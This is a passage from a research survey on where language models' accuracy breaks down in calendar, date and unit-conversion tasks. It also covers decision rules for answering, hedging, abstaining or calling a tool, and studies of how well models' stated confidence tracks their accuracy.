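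The test includes 500 realistic questions, which GPT-5 Pro wrote and three people checked. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 nano got 73% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 58%. Four small open models got between 10% and 28%.

These scores probably understate what the models can do. The models could write only 128 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and some failures were formatting errors. When the prompt explained the required format and the clock rules, the share of Microsoft's Phi-4 replies that were validly formatted rose from 54% to 100%, and the model's accuracy rose from 28% to 45%.

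Training on about 60,000 computer-generated examples helped much more with similar examples than with realistic questions. The fine-tuned models got 75% to 87% of new computer-generated questions right. On the realistic questions, the three models with usable results got 37% to 45% right. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. For 25 of the 500 realistic questions, the answer key has a date where the training examples have a week number, and one model gave no answer to 68 questions. These problems are too small to explain differences of 36 to 47 percentage points. A developer who tested these models only on questions like their training examples would misjudge where their competence ends.

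One accepted answer in this test is "ABSTAIN", which means the requested time doesn't exist. For example, 2:30 am may not exist on the night when clocks go forward. A model with perfect knowledge of the clock rules should still abstain in such cases, so the test's abstention scores don't show whether a model recognizes its own limits.

The Japanese calendar has an exception that is easier to isolate. It counts years within an era, and a new era begins when a new emperor takes the throne. The Heisei era ended on 30 April 2019, in its 31st year, and Reiwa 1 began the next day. In *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and several models built for Japanese converted years between the Japanese and Gregorian calendars almost perfectly.

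In a further test, models had to give the date ten years after a given one, and a new era always began in between. Ten years after Heisei 27 is Reiwa 7, but models sometimes answered "Heisei 37", a year that never existed. They added 27 and 10 correctly but ignored the change of era. A program can easily detect an impossible year, unlike a date that is off by one day.

### Dates that are rare in training data

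Models did better on some changes of era than on others. The Japanese model llm-jp-3-13b got 99% of questions right when they crossed from Heisei to Reiwa and 82% when they crossed from Showa to Heisei. On the two older changes, in 1912 and 1926, it and the other open models did badly. Sasaki and colleagues searched this model's training text and found that its accuracy was higher for changes where the text mentioned years in the new era more often, with a correlation of 0.996. That correlation rests on four changes of era and one model, so other differences between the eras could also explain it.

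*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested the effect of distance from the present more directly. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date five days later in another. The questions cover the Gregorian, Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Indian Shaka calendars, with "today" set to 1 July of every fifth year from 1960 to 2060. Each of six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received 37,380 questions.

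The models averaged 34.5%. Even this overstates their ability, because half of the questions are yes-or-no questions to which the correct answer is always yes. A program that always answered "yes" would score 50%. On questions that asked for a date, average accuracy was about 25%.

The models' accuracy dropped sharply for future dates. Longer intervals can't explain the drop, because Miao and colleagues used the same intervals for every year, and the rules of these calendars don't generally get harder after the present day. The models may be partly recalling dates from their training text, which contains fewer future dates. They were also 4 to 17 percentage points more accurate when converting from the Gregorian calendar than into it. Miao and colleagues suggest that conversions from the Gregorian calendar are more common in training text.

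Web search raised GPT-4o's accuracy on future dates by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the models lacked more than a fact. When GPT-4o could write code that called a calendar-conversion function, it averaged 95.3%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length, averaged 59.3% without such a tool. These models are old now, and newer ones may do much better unaided.

### The steps of a unit conversion

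To convert a unit, a model has to recall the conversion factor, decide whether to multiply or divide, and do the calculation. Squared units make the factor easier to get wrong. For example, a yard is 3 feet, so a square yard is 3 × 3 = 9 square feet. To convert 45 square feet to square yards, the model should divide, because a square yard is larger than a square foot, and 45 ÷ 9 = 5 square yards.

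| What the model does | Answer in square yards | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Converts correctly | 45 ÷ 9 = 5 | none |
| Uses the factor for lengths | 45 ÷ 3 = 15 | 3 times too large |
| Multiplies instead of dividing | 45 × 9 = 405 | 81 times too large |
| Changes the unit but not the number | 45 | 9 times too large |
| Miscalculates 45 ÷ 9 | for example, 6 | 1.2 times too large |

Both 5 and 15 square yards are reasonable sizes for a carpet, so a user might not notice that the model forgot to square the conversion factor. The same kind of mistake can cause a much larger error with other units. A cubic metre is 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 cubic centimetres, so a model that converts cubic metres to cubic centimetres with a factor of 100 gives an answer 10,000 times too small.

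### Errors by a power of ten

*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested whether models give the same answer to a problem when a quantity in it is expressed differently, for instance in centimetres instead of metres. Mistral Small 4, GPT-OSS-20B and three versions of Qwen3.5 each answered 1,000 problems with converted units.

Mistral Small 4 solved only 69.9% of the problems with changed units, although it had solved 98% of the same problems in their original units. The other four models solved between 97.1% and 99.9%. One problem asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards that are each 330 centimetres long. Mistral Small 4 correctly calculated 11 × 330 = 3630 centimetres, but gave its final answer as 3630 metres instead of 36.3.

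Of the model's 301 errors, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by a factor of 100 and 99 by a factor of 1,000. The model may have calculated in the smaller unit and then changed only the label. The answers alone don't prove this, since using the wrong conversion factor can also put an answer off by a power of ten.

The error rate varied by type of problem. Mistral Small 4 correctly answered 98% of the problems about adding volumes but only 44% of those about several equal lengths and 61% of those about a fraction of a container's capacity. Its replies were typically 11 tokens long, while the Qwen models usually wrote more than 150. Writing out the conversion might have prevented some of the errors, but Atta-Duncan didn't test this.

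Atta-Duncan scored every answer in two ways to separate real mistakes from formatting problems. The strict scoring used a program that couldn't read numbers like 1.494 × 10^4, even though the prompt didn't forbid them. For the audited scoring, Atta-Duncan removed formatting such as bold type, rewrote these numbers so the program could read them, and ran the program again.

This raised Mistral Small 4's score on problems stated in scientific notation from 0.5% to 99.6%, so nearly all its apparent failures on them came from the scoring program. Its unit score stayed at 69.9%. The program could read "3630 meters", but the number was wrong. A system that checks only the format of an answer would miss this error.

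Atta-Duncan also tested whether disagreement among a model's answers could signal uncertainty. Each model answered the same problem in three forms, such as with a decimal, with a fraction and in a different unit. The answers disagreed in 122 of 1,200 cases, but the final answer was right in 121 of those. The models made very few errors on these problems, so there was little for the check to catch. Even so, a user who saw a warning in each of the 122 cases would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

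### Rare and mixed units

Much of the older evidence comes from *NUMCoT*, in which Xu, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT and six other early models on 18 common units at three levels of difficulty. An easy question was to convert 856 grams to milligrams, and a hard one was to add 81 days to 4 days and 387 hours. Accuracy fell at each harder level. Many errors came from confusing the sizes of related units, such as decimetres and centimetres.

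For common units, recalling the conversion factor was probably not the main difficulty, although Xu and colleagues conclude that models struggle to memorize the factors. In their tests, ChatGPT got 80% of the English questions right when the prompt included worked examples, and 76% when it also gave the conversion factors. The other six models also did worse when given the factors.

Rare units should be a better test of recall. On problems from ancient Chinese mathematics books, no model got more than 9% right, and supplying the conversion factors made little difference here too. But these problems also write numbers in words and use many fractions, which the models often misread, so we can't tell from the low scores how much of the difficulty came from the units.

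### Unit changes that pass unnoticed

A unit can also change in the middle of a calculation. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school maths problem and had them finish it. In one version, they converted a value to another unit, so that 240 minutes became 14,400 seconds. Nothing in the solution was false, but the model had to notice the new unit.

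Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.2%. The drop was 33 percentage points for the small Ministral 3B, 20 for GPT-4o mini, 8 for GPT-5.2 and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only the drops for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o mini were statistically significant. When asked for an answer in minutes, GPT-4o mini once gave 9,600 seconds without mentioning the change of unit.

Aravindan and Kejriwal also inserted wrong calculations, such as 42 + 14 = 54. These did more damage on average, but models often pointed them out or started checking the earlier steps. The researchers report that unit errors more often passed through "silently", and that larger models had less of an advantage in handling them.

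Some of the drop may not reflect real errors. Many of the questions didn't name a unit for the answer, and the answer key held a single number. If the question is only "How long will it take?", 14,400 seconds is as correct as 4 hours, but the scoring would count it as wrong. An answer in seconds could still cause trouble if another program reads the number and treats it as hours.

### What this means for warning signals

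| | Arithmetic | Dates | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where errors tend to occur | Long numbers | Long day counts, special rules, and rare calendars or years | Skipped conversions, confused units and possibly rare factors |
| How far off the answer may be | Often only a few digits | One day or hour after a missed exception, or months after a failed count | Often a power of ten or another conversion factor |
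| What could trigger a warning | The length of the numbers and the operation | An exception within the interval, or an unfamiliar calendar or year | A change of unit, or an answer of an unlikely size |

In arithmetic, carry errors and other slips become more likely as numbers get longer. A model can therefore judge the risk from the problem before it starts, and can make its warning gradually stronger for longer numbers.

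A gradual warning works less well for dates. A model instructed to express doubt only about intervals longer than a year will give no warning when it adds one minute to 1:59 am on the night clocks go forward. It needs to check for particular exceptions, but it can't check for those it hasn't learned. If it treats 2100 as a leap year, it won't flag its answer as unusual. A date library avoids this problem because it applies the rules even when the model misses an exception.

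For units, the size of the numbers in the question is a poor guide to the risk of error. The multiplication 11 × 330 is easy, and Mistral Small 4 got it right. A check at the end would be more useful, because 11 boards of a little over 3 metres each can't total 3,630 metres. This check catches answers that are off by a power of ten, but it would miss many of the small errors common in multiplication. It also doesn't help much when the user has no idea how large the answer should be.

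The evidence for units is the thinnest of the three. Most of the power-of-ten errors come from one model and two types of problem, and the main study of rare units used models from 2023 or earlier. None of these studies reports accuracy separately for squared and cubed units or for temperatures. Nobody has yet measured how accuracy changes with the rarity of a conversion factor, as researchers have with the length of numbers.

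## When should a model answer, express doubt, abstain or use a tool?

Near the limits of its competence, a model is right only some of the time. Whether it should still answer depends on how likely it is to be right, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and what alternatives it has. A 90% chance that a date is correct is enough for settling a bet but probably not for filing a court document.

### Answering or abstaining

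Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ (lambda). So λ is the harm of a wrong answer compared with the benefit of a right one. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ

The expected score for answering is more than 0, the score for abstaining, when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li note in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) that λ can depend on the use. They suggest 1 for homework help, so the model should answer when p is above 50%, and 100 for medical diagnosis, so it should answer only when p is above about 99%. If λ is 0, there is no penalty for a wrong answer and the model should always answer.

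The engineer C. K. Chow derived this kind of rule for machines that read printed characters, in papers published in 1957 and 1970. Such a machine could reject a smudged character and leave it to a person, so researchers call this the *reject option*. Chow showed that the machine should reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading is below a fixed threshold. If an error loses 1 point and a rejection loses t points compared with a correct reading, the threshold is 1 − t. In the scoring above, an error loses 1 + λ points compared with a right answer and abstaining loses 1, so t is 1/(1 + λ) and the threshold is again λ/(1 + λ).

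### Adding a tool

Suppose the model can also use a calculator. Let q be the probability that it gets the right answer this way, which requires writing the correct expression and copying the result correctly, and let c be the number of points deducted for the call. The expected score from using the calculator is q(1 + λ) − λ − c. This is higher than the expected score from answering unaided when p is below q − c/(1 + λ), and higher than the score from abstaining when it is positive.

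In an invented example, a wrong answer loses 4 points, the tool gives the right answer 99% of the time, and each call deducts 0.05 points. Let p be the probability that the model's own answer is right. Without a tool, the model should abstain when p is below 4/5 = 0.80. With one, it should use the tool when p is below 0.99 − 0.05/5 = 0.98. The tool's expected score is 0.99 × 5 − 4 − 0.05 = 0.90, compared with 0 for abstaining, so the model never needs to abstain while the tool is available.

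We can turn these thresholds into lengths with Bie and colleagues' coin-flip model of addition. A random sum has about 0.19 close carries per digit. If a language model gets each of them wrong 1% of the time, another invented value, its chance of getting an n-digit sum right is 0.99 to the power 0.19n. This drops below 98% at 11 digits and below 80% at 117. The model should therefore start using a calculator at 11 digits, but without one it should abstain only from 117. The gap is large because a calculator call loses only 0.05 points, while abstaining gives up the whole value of a likely right answer.

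The next table repeats the calculation for other values of λ.

| Cost of a wrong answer (λ) | Without a tool, abstain when p is below | Length at which this starts | With a tool, use it when p is below | Length at which this starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never | 94% | 33 digits |
| 1 | 50% | 363 digits | 96.5% | 19 digits |
| 4 | 80% | 117 digits | 98% | 11 digits |
| 25 | 96.2% | 21 digits | 98.8% | 7 digits |
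| 100 | 99.0% | 6 digits | never | never |

In the last row, the tool isn't reliable enough. One error cancels 100 right answers, so a tool that is right 99% of the time has an expected score of −0.06, and the model should abstain when there are 6 or more digits. The tool would have to be right at least 99.06% of the time to be worth using. These figures assume that all the tool's failures are silent. If some produce an error message, the model can still abstain after seeing it.

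All these lengths depend on the assumed error rate, and would roughly double if the model got half as many close carries wrong. The same formula applies to long written reasoning, where q is its accuracy and c is the penalty for the extra time and text.

### Adding an expression of doubt

The scoring so far doesn't cover hedged answers, such as "I think it's 10,414, but please check." The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, includes them in a ranking of five outcomes (OpenAI, 2025). From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

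Setting thresholds requires scores as well as a ranking, and the scores here are invented to fit the ranking. Suppose a hedged right answer scores 0.9 instead of 1, because the user spends some time checking it, and a hedged wrong answer scores −2 instead of −4, because the user catches half of the errors. The expected score for hedging is 0.9p − 2(1 − p) = 2.9p − 2. Hedging therefore beats abstaining when p is above 69% and beats a plain answer when p is below 95%. With the same addition errors as before, a model without a calculator should give a plain answer for up to 25 digits, hedge for 26 to 194, and abstain for 195 or more.

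Hedging thus replaces some plain answers and some abstentions, but not calculator use, because a hedged answer scores less than 0.90 if it could be wrong.

### What each signal lets the user do

"Expressing doubt" covers several different signals. Suppose a user asks for 4,817 × 6,392, which is 30,790,264.

| Signal | Possible reply | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "30,790,264. I'm about 85% sure." | Compare it with their own threshold, or check the least certain answers first |
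| Verbal hedge | "I think it's 30,790,264, but I may have made a mistake." | Decide to check, without knowing how great the risk is |
| Approximate answer with bounds | "Between 30.2 and 31.4 million." | Make a rough plan, or reject an exact figure outside the range |
| Partial answer | "4,817 × 6,000 is 28,902,000. You still need to add 4,817 × 392." | Finish the rest with a calculator |
| Refusal | "I can't calculate this reliably." | Look for the answer elsewhere |
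| Disclosed tool call | "A calculator gives 30,790,264 for 4817 × 6392." | Check the expression and run it again |

Bounds are especially useful in arithmetic because a model can often find them with easier calculations. In this example, it can multiply 4,800 by 6,300 for the lower bound and 4,900 by 6,400 for the upper one. If both products are right, the range must contain the answer. But the range doesn't help a user who needs the exact amount for an invoice, and it won't reveal a small error in an exact answer.

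A partial answer makes sense when a model is uncertain about only part of a problem. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) compares two models on a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is C. Both assign C a probability of 40%. The first assigns most of the rest to A (31%) and B (27%), while the second assigns 39% to "I don't know". A threshold on the probability of C treats the two models alike, which is fine if they can only answer C or abstain. If they can also give partial answers, the first could tell the user that the answer is almost certainly A, B or C, while the second would do better to answer "I don't know".

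Users need to see the tool call because a calculator will correctly compute the wrong expression if the model has misread the question. If they see only the result, they have more reason to trust it than if the model had done the arithmetic itself. If they also see "11 × 330", they can notice that the model didn't convert the centimetres to metres.

A model can't signal doubt or abstain if the reply format has no room for it, as in Sato's multiplication test. A developer who wants only a number, for instance because another program will read it, should also define a value that means "no reliable answer", or a separate field for the probability that the number is correct.

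When a model acts on a user's behalf, it needs ways to stop safely besides saying "I don't know". If it has converted half of a database from feet to metres, that response alone would leave the data worse than before. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists other options, including undoing the model's changes, telling the user that it is stuck and handing the task to another model.

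### What developers ask of their models

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The greater the uncertainty and the potential harm, the more explicit the model should be. Uncertainty corresponds to p and potential harm to λ, although OpenAI doesn't set a threshold.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how a model's competence can vary within a single task. An MD5 hash is a 32-character code computed from a piece of text by a fixed procedure. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model can recall it, and OpenAI wants the model to give it. Adding "if I remember correctly" counts as a minor fault. For the hash of "gremlin", which the model is unlikely to have memorized, OpenAI wants it to say that it isn't sure and recommend a program that computes hashes. A made-up hash violates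 the guideline even with a hedge, but leaving out the hedge is worse.

OpenAI also distinguishes between ways of abstaining. A model that tries several approaches to a competition maths problem and then admits that it couldn't solve it commits a minor fault, while one that immediately says the problem is too hard commits a violation. The simple scoring rule gives both replies 0 points. OpenAI's distinction is sensible when an attempt takes little compute, since the model may learn by trying whether it can solve the problem.

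OpenAI wants models to express doubt in everyday language rather than percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. This suits casual conversation, but users don't normally get the number they would need to apply their own threshold. For uncertain quantities, OpenAI recommends round numbers and ranges, such as "100–150 species" instead of "127 species". That works for estimating how many large animal species died out in the last ice age, but a user who asks for a long sum usually wants the exact answer.

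On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganized around five values that include honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value requires a model to be truthful about its knowledge, actions and uncertainty. OpenAI also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. This overall similarity doesn't establish that the 2025 ranking or the hash example is still in force.

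The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models likewise says that Claude should acknowledge when it doesn't know something and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

These documents describe what developers want, and models' actual behaviour can differ. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reported that GPT-4o complied with the version then in force on 72% of test prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. These figures are weak evidence about how the models express doubt, because the test averages fewer than three prompts per requirement (596 prompts for 225 requirements) and Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for uncertainty. They left tool use for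 a later version of the test.

### Users may learn to ignore warnings

In the hedging example, the hedge helped because some users checked the answer. If nobody checks, a hedged wrong answer does as much harm as a confident one, and the hedge only makes right answers less useful. This is likely to happen when a model attaches a warning to every calculation.

The remedy is to warn only where errors are common. The model described earlier gets all of 800 short sums right but only 40 of 200 long ones. If it warns about every sum, 16% of its 1,000 warnings will concern a wrong answer. Warning only about the long sums would raise that share to 80% and still cover all 160 errors. Atta-Duncan's disagreement check did far worse, since nearly all its warnings were false alarms.

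Some false alarms are unavoidable. With the invented scores above, a model should hedge even when it is 94% accurate, although about 16 out of 17 of those hedged answers will be right. So if a calculator is available, it's better to use it and drop the warning.

### Abstention withholds right answers

A model loses more by abstaining when its answers would more often have been right. Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with different penalties for wrong answers and tested them on hard problems from a maths benchmark.

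| Penalty in training (λ) | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 88.6% | 11.4% | almost never |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The mild penalty nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by only about one percentage point. The severe penalty led to a much larger loss of right answers, about three for every error avoided, compared with the version trained without a penalty. It is better than no penalty only if a wrong answer does at least three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

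Arora and colleagues found a much better trade-off on problems from AIME, a difficult American school maths competition. Training a small model to abstain cut its wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems and its right answers by only 3.1 percentage points, so it avoided more than 20 errors for each right answer it lost. Both the methods and the initial error rates differed between the two benchmarks. The model was usually wrong on AIME, so most abstentions replaced errors, whereas most answers on the easier benchmark were right.

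A developer can also limit what users lose when a model abstains. The model can give a partial answer or a range instead of no answer, and the developer can send questions it declines to a stronger model or a person.

### Always using a tool may be simpler

A model that sends every calculation to a calculator doesn't need an estimate of where its competence ends. This is an advantage because an unnecessary call is a much smaller mistake than a missed one. In the invented example with λ = 4, using the calculator for a three-digit sum loses about 0.07 points compared with answering unaided, while failing to use it for a 100-digit sum loses about 0.77 points. A model with an uncertain estimate of its own accuracy should therefore favour the tool. For bare calculations, always using the calculator is a good default if one is available and calls use few resources.

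The case for using a tool is weaker when the tool can return misleading results. Wu and colleagues asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B to describe 500 people and things, once without web search and once with it. Search raised its average score from 0.61 to 0.76, but 48 of the 150 answers that were highly accurate without search became worse with it. For the stronger GPT-5.5, always searching raised the score only from 0.85 to 0.86. Searching only when it improved the answer would have given 0.94, but no real system could count on reaching that figure, because Wu and colleagues calculated it after seeing both results.

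A calculator has no such noise, but the model still has to recognize that a problem contains a calculation and set it up correctly. If a model confuses square feet with feet, it will probably be wrong with or without the calculator, so p and q are both low and the model should ask a question, express doubt or abstain. A model that always uses a tool also needs a fallback for when the tool is unavailable.

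### Users differ in how much an error costs them

A model often can't tell whether a sum is a student's homework or part of a drug dose calculation. The prompt can state the penalty for a wrong answer, but models may still rarely abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school maths, medical and graduate-level science questions. They told the models that they could abstain and that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. Even at the highest penalty, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that gets 10% wrong and the rest right averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains scores 0.

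Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the models could abstain but that training led them to answer anyway. However, overconfident models would produce the same results if they rated nearly all their answers above the threshold.

Training can make a model more responsive to such instructions. Arora and colleagues trained a single model on instructions for five levels of caution, ranging from attempting every question to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model to adjust to a stated penalty, but it abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and it performed worse than separate models trained for each penalty.

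A model can also let the user decide by giving a probability with its answer. An answer with an 85% chance of being right is good enough for someone with a λ of 4, whose threshold is 80%, but not for someone with a λ of 25, whose threshold is 96%. The same reply can serve both if the 85% is accurate for that kind of question.

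## Does a model's stated confidence fall where its accuracy falls?

The thresholds for answering or abstaining all depend on p, the probability that the model's answer is right. If a model's estimate of p stays high on long sums, it will answer them even when it should abstain.

The best-known early evidence is about refusals rather than stated probabilities. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, drawn from OpenAI's GPT models (GPT-3 to GPT-4) and the open LLaMA and BLOOM families. One of their five tasks was addition. It used 3,142 pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits and 15 wordings of the request. They measured difficulty by the number of carries, which best matched what survey respondents expected to be hard, and converted it to a 0–100 scale that estimates the percentage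 of people who would fail. The sum 24427 + 7120 scores 35, and one sum of a 22-digit and a 20-digit number scores 99.

Zhou and colleagues sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Larger models and those with more post-training gave more correct answers. They also gave more incorrect ones because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Models did not generally avoid hard questions more often than easy ones, although they got more of the hard ones wrong.

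Not all of this was a loss of caution, because "avoidant" covered any reply that wasn't an answer, including the irrelevant text that the earliest models often produced. When later models avoided a question, they were more likely to say that they didn't know, though not consistently.

In a second survey, people judged whether the models' replies were correct. Participants reliably caught wrong answers only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. On other questions, they often accepted wrong answers, even when they could recognize the question as hard. Zhou and colleagues plot these mistakes against difficulty but don't give an overall rate. Most participants weren't experts, and none of the models used tools or extended reasoning.

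### Three ways to measure confidence

A refusal doesn't show whether confidence falls gradually, so researchers need a confidence score for each answer. They have three main ways to get one without probes, which read a model's internal activations.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 in a separate request after each answer. This method works with any model and takes only a few extra tokens, but the numbers tend to be too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

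A model's confidence levels for different answers may also be inconsistent with each other. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. The four values should add up to 100%, but their average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers. It was between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. A developer may therefore get a less inflated number by presenting the answer as someone else's.

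The second way is to read the probabilities the model computes for its tokens. This takes almost no extra computation, but many companies don't release the probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, *I-CALM* (2026) uses the probability of the chosen letter. In a free-form answer, the uncertainty spans many tokens, and some of it may concern only the format, such as whether to put commas in a number.

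Written reasoning makes token probabilities harder to use as a measure of confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model has concluded in its reasoning that the answer is C, it will assign a high probability to C when it answers. The probability then shows that the answer matches the reasoning, which may be wrong.

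The third way is to ask the same question several times, choosing tokens with some randomness, and measure how often the answers agree. Asking five times takes about five times as much computation. In a test on grading students' work, *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that agreement among five answers was 38% worse calibrated than the number the model gave when asked for its confidence. One reason is that five answers allow only a few levels of confidence.

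Agreement between answers can also be low when the answers are correct. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that confidence fell as the number of correct answers rose, although accuracy improved. A sum has only one correct answer, but it can be written in different ways, so a program that compares answers needs to recognize that 240 minutes and 4 hours are the same.

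Comparing a model's repeated attempts catches some kinds of error better than others. The model in the earlier example gets 1% of close carries wrong, so it adds two 100-digit numbers correctly 82% of the time. If errors in separate attempts are independent, two matching answers will be right about 99.8% of the time, because two attempts rarely go wrong in exactly the same way. But a model that treats 2100 as a leap year may give the same wrong date every time.

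### Calibration and discrimination

*Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The model in the earlier example gets all of 800 short sums and 40 of 200 long ones right. If it states 84% confidence every time, it is calibrated overall, but its AUROC is 0.5. If it states 99% for short sums and 95% for long ones, it is badly overconfident about the long ones, but its AUROC is 0.98. A developer who has measured the model's accuracy can correct the overconfidence by replacing 99% with 100% and 95% with 20%, but no such replacement can distinguish short sums from long ones if the model states 84% for both.

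A model can have an AUROC of 0.98 without being able to detect its own mistakes. In this example, the model gives the same confidence to the 40 long sums it gets right and the 160 it gets wrong. To separate detecting mistakes from recognizing difficult inputs, *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) groups questions by objective difficulty, such as the ratio between two places' populations, and tests whether confidence predicts accuracy within each group. Recognizing difficult inputs is enough for choosing when to use a calculator, but checking finished answers also requires detecting mistakes.

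### Confidence falls too little

Michael and colleagues used a task called LifeEval to test how confidence responds to difficulty. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability.

Across 11 models, average confidence was 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the guesses had a 92.0% chance of being right, and 34.2% for the 1-year range, where they had a 9.6% chance. Confidence fell by 46 points between the two, while the chance of being right fell by 82. The models were underconfident on the easiest questions and overconfident on the hardest.

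Models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The last column of the table shows how fast each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty. A value of 0 means confidence fell about as fast as accuracy, and 1 means it hardly fell at all.

| Model | Average chance of being right | Average stated confidence | Growth of overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 |
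| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.09 |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 |

These models were almost equally accurate, so accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model signals its limits. GPT-4o was only 5 points too confident on average, but its confidence fell less than half as much as its accuracy as difficulty increased.

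Lowering confidence as accuracy falls is probably easier on LifeEval than on arithmetic. The LifeEval question states the range, and guessing within 1 year is obviously harder than guessing within 20. To estimate its chance of adding two 60-digit numbers correctly, a model needs information about its own error rate.

The same pattern appears in newer models that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three open models to predict their success on two sets of such tasks. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder set, their success rates were 10 to 24 points lower, but their overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points, so their average predictions fell almost as much as their success rates.

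A model's stated confidence can follow its accuracy well on average and still be far off on individual tasks. Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success on one task that it solved once in 32 attempts, and an 88% chance on another that it never solved.

### Predictions before and after an attempt

A model that is choosing between answering and using a tool needs to estimate its chances before it starts. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them try. They switched off extended reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before estimating. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models generally weren't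 better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve.

Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine contracts in sequence. Each contract paid $1 if the model solved a task and deducted $1 if it failed. This is the scoring rule with λ = 1, so a model should accept a contract when its chance of success is above 50%. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and told it the result of each attempt.

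Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It made better use of its ranking of the tasks by being more selective, though the ranking itself hadn't improved. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and earned almost nothing. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the poor results came mainly from overconfidence.

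An attempt at a task should provide more information about the chance of success, but it may not improve the estimate of that chance. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt.

| Model | Actual success | Average prediction after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
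|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Discrimination was slightly worse after the attempt for all three models. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, and even the best scores could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution made the copy of the model reviewing it too confident.

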